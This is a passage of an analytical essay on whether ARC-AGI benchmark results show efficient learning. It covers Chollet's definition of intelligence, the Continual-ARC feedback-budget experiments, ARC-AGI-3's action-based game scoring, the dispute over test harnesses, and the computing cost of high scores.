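One might reject the first premise because intelligence is more than efficient learning. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet says that other definitions may be equally valid. This is a good reason not to call a high-scoring model unintelligent, but it doesn't help to show that the model learns efficiently.

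The second premise is more open to dispute. People also start with a lot of knowledge, some from evolution and much more from childhood. Chollet replies that evolution can pass on very little. He argues that genes record only what affected survival and stayed the same over very long periods, and that humans share most of this with other primates.

This answer works better for evolution than for childhood. An adult attempting an ARC puzzle has spent decades looking at tables, tiles, drawings and games. Nobody has measured how much of that experience is relevant, so the value of *P* for people is unknown. Unlike some models, however, most people have not practised on thousands of ARC puzzles.

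Chollet also exempts strategies for learning from what he counts as a head start, because he treats them as part of intelligence itself. He counts only knowledge about the world, although he concedes that the boundary is partly subjective. The exemption would help a model that had learned from practice puzzles how to infer rules from example pairs, but not one that had mostly memorised ways to fill columns. The experiments on synthetic training and on retraining could not separate these two effects.

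Another reply is that general training isn't practice for the puzzles. Chollet's formula counts only the information that shortens the solution, and most of the trillions of words a language model has read, which critics often cite, are irrelevant to column-fill. The relevant measure is how many ARC-like puzzles the model has seen, which outsiders don't know for commercial models. The second premise may therefore be true of NVARC's system, whose training data is public, and false of some other model with a much higher score.

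Defenders can also point out that each hidden task has its own rule and only a few demonstration pairs. Chollet was impressed by this in 2024, crediting o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024). In 2026 his foundation still held that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, even though it believed they had practised heavily. This argument is a strong reply to anyone who says the models only recall stored answers, but a weak reply to the critique, because Novice and Veteran also get the same three pairs.

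The last reply is that the price of a run is not evidence that a system needs many examples. When o3 wrote 1,024 chains of reasoning about a puzzle, it saw no more demonstrations than when it wrote six. Chollet's 2019 paper lists computation, time, energy and risk as separate kinds of efficiency that others might add to the formula. This also somewhat weakens Pfister and Jud's objection, at least as a point about learning, because a system that tries a million rules against three demonstration pairs still uses only those three pairs.

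The modest version of the critique still holds despite these replies. A score on static puzzles can't show whether a system is Novice or Veteran, and tests that measure how much information a system uses provide better evidence.

### Paying for examples

Chollet suggested in 2019 that an improved ARC might let the test-taker ask for examples and submit answers repeatedly, and base the score on how much feedback the test-taker used. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood built such a test in *Continual-ARC*, published in November 2026.

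A learner works through 200 grids from 25 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. Hodel's re-ARC generators supply a new grid each time a task returns, which may be after about thirty other grids. The learner sees the input grid and a label for the task, but no demonstrations. It can request up to eight demonstration pairs. Each pair uses one point, as does each wrong answer, and failing after eight wrong answers uses the full budget of 16 points.

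On its first visit to column-fill, a learner might request two pairs and give one wrong answer, which uses 3 of the 16 points, or 19%. On a later visit, the grid might be much larger and the cell a different colour, but a learner that remembered the rule could answer without using any points.

After the 200 grids, the researchers freeze the learner and give it two tests. One has new grids from the same 25 tasks. The other has 100 evaluation tasks that were not among the 25. They compare the share of the budget it uses, *U*, with the share *U*₀ used by the same system when they wipe its memory before every grid:

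share saved = (*U*₀ − *U*) / *U*₀.

Most of the experiments used two models, Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. Some learners kept notes or programs without changing the model's weights. In one experiment, the researchers instead trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen between rounds to imitate GLM's responses to the situations Qwen had reached.

| What the learner keeps | Qwen, same tasks | Qwen, new tasks | GLM, same tasks | GLM, new tasks |
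|---|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations it bought | 37% | −1% | 44% | −2% |
| A tested program for each task | 65% | 3% | 81% | 5% |
| Its own notes, in an agent harness | −1% | −1% | 25% | 0% |
| Notes, with expert instructions on what to store | 3% | −2% to 3% | 74% | 7% |
| Weights trained to imitate GLM | 57% | 29% | – | – |

On new tasks, the retrained Qwen was the only learner in the table whose saving was clearly above zero. Stored programs unsurprisingly failed, because a program that fills columns is of no use for another rule. Notes brought no measurable benefit either. They might have helped, because Hodel's generators build the rules from a shared library of 160 basic functions, and an agent could have recorded these shared functions and reused them.

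The poor results for notes on familiar tasks reflect the harness more than the models. GLM wrote down a rule for every task, but its harness displayed only six stored entries at a time and selected them before the next task was known. As a result, GLM saw the right rule only 40 of the 154 times a task came back. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, saved between 62% and 72% on familiar tasks in three harnesses once the researchers told it to write, test and reuse programs.

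Qwen's 29% saving is the most interesting result for the critique because it came from practice on only 25 rules. Frozen after training, Qwen solved 47 to 52 of the 100 new tasks per attempt, up from 18 before. Untrained Qwen solved 31 tasks in a simpler setup without a harness, so part of this gain came from learning to operate the harness. The saving rose to 40% with practice on 50 tasks and was about the same, 39%, with 100.

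But this learning took a lot of experience. The 16-point budget covers demonstrations and wrong answers, but not the responses of the stronger model that Qwen imitated, and GLM also read expert instructions. By Chollet's measure, all the relevant information in those responses counts as experience. The supposedly new tasks have also been public since 2019, so either model's original training data may have included them. Lenton and colleagues will test future entries on 50 private rules, which should help, although AI agents wrote those rules and no person has tried them.

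The study shows that a system can remember a skill without getting better at learning new ones. It tested mostly small models on the easiest ARC collection and gives no human results for comparison.

### Games scored by the number of moves

ARC-AGI-3 does have human results. It consists of 135 small games, each played on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. The player has a few keys, an undo action and in some games a click, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. In a column-fill game, for example, the player would have to discover, without seeing any finished columns, that clicking a coloured cell fills the cells below it and that filling the right columns completes the level.

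The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions for a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)²,

up to a limit slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with three levels, the weights would be 1, 2 and 3, so a model that matched people on the first level, took twice as many actions on the second and failed the third would score

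(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 25%.

Pfister and Jud's objection is much weaker here, because each real trial counts against the score. The number of actions is also a fair proxy for experience, Chollet's *E*, since a player learns about the game by acting in it. The score still does not account for priors, his *P*.

The foundation compares models with the median player among those who completed the level, so people who never completed it don't lower the standard. Until April 2026 it used the second-best of about ten first-time players. The change raised scores by about half a point, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The same page lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which only 145 (42%) reached the end. In one game, only 2 of 14 did. As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that people can solve every game means only that at least two people solved each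 one.

The best machine score at the launch in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic still scored below 1% when the foundation analysed 160 of their games. Scores then rose quickly, to an official 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder.

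| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – | OpenAI |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – | The Decoder |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Dec 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| Dec 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
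| Dec 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that it described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. This looks like learning an unfamiliar system from little experience, which the test is meant to measure.

Practice on similar games could explain part of the rise. The foundation calls this a form of overfitting and says only that it will discount such gains as far as possible. Dense practice should be harder on these games than on the static puzzles, because developers have 25 public games to imitate instead of more than a thousand public tasks, and the foundation deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones. Outsiders still can't tell how many invented games a commercial model has trained on.

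### The dispute over the harness

The table has two columns of scores because OpenAI and the foundation disagreed about how to run the test. The foundation wanted to measure models that nobody had specially prepared, so it gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. It had seen a harness from Duke University raise Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game. On another game, which the harness's designers had not seen, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that such gains came from human strategies written for particular games.

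OpenAI objected to the official harness discarding the model's private reasoning after every action, which meant the model had to work out the game again from only its earlier moves and brief notes. Once that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two general settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

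The Decoder compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. That comparison looks unfair because Opus 5's score appears to be an official one from the hidden games, which are harder.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he regards settings as fair if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers makes comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores both from its standard harness, in which a model can pass notes to itself, and from adapters that preserve the model's reasoning.

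The adapter scores seem more appropriate for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and nobody regards that as outside help. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, provided readers understand that it also tests how well a model copes with losing its earlier reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra gains about 30 points from its adapter and Gemini 4 Argon almost 48, so the ranking in the standard column may not reflect which model learns best.

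Handmade strategies are less useful than the foundation's early tests suggested. Tufa Labs won the contest's first milestone prize in June 2026 with a system in which an open model explores the games by writing and running Python. The team told ARC Prize that the model played worse with tools they had designed by hand than when it improvised.

### Few actions and a large bill

A model can use fewer actions than people and still cost far more to run. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* counts only moves that affect the game, not reasoning, tool calls or internal retries, so a model may write thousands of words before making a single move. If its harness lets it run code, it can also return to mass trial and error by building a simulation of the game, trying thousands of moves there and playing only the best sequence. But the simulation has to be accurate, and the model can make it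 so only by learning from the few real moves it has seen.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the 55 semi-private games at a cost of $18,817, or about $342 per game. A human tester earns roughly $18 to $21 for each game they finish, including a share of the session fee. Judged only by the number of actions it takes, the model learns these games at least as efficiently as a typical successful player, but judged by cost it is much less efficient. The two measures can disagree because the number of actions reflects how much the model had to observe, while the cost reflects how much it computed.

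A high score needn't take so much computation. Frieder scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 with an open model on one graphics processor in nine hours. Frieder's agents tested guesses about each game in short sequences of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, so the agents stored what they learned about each game only in those files and the model's working context.
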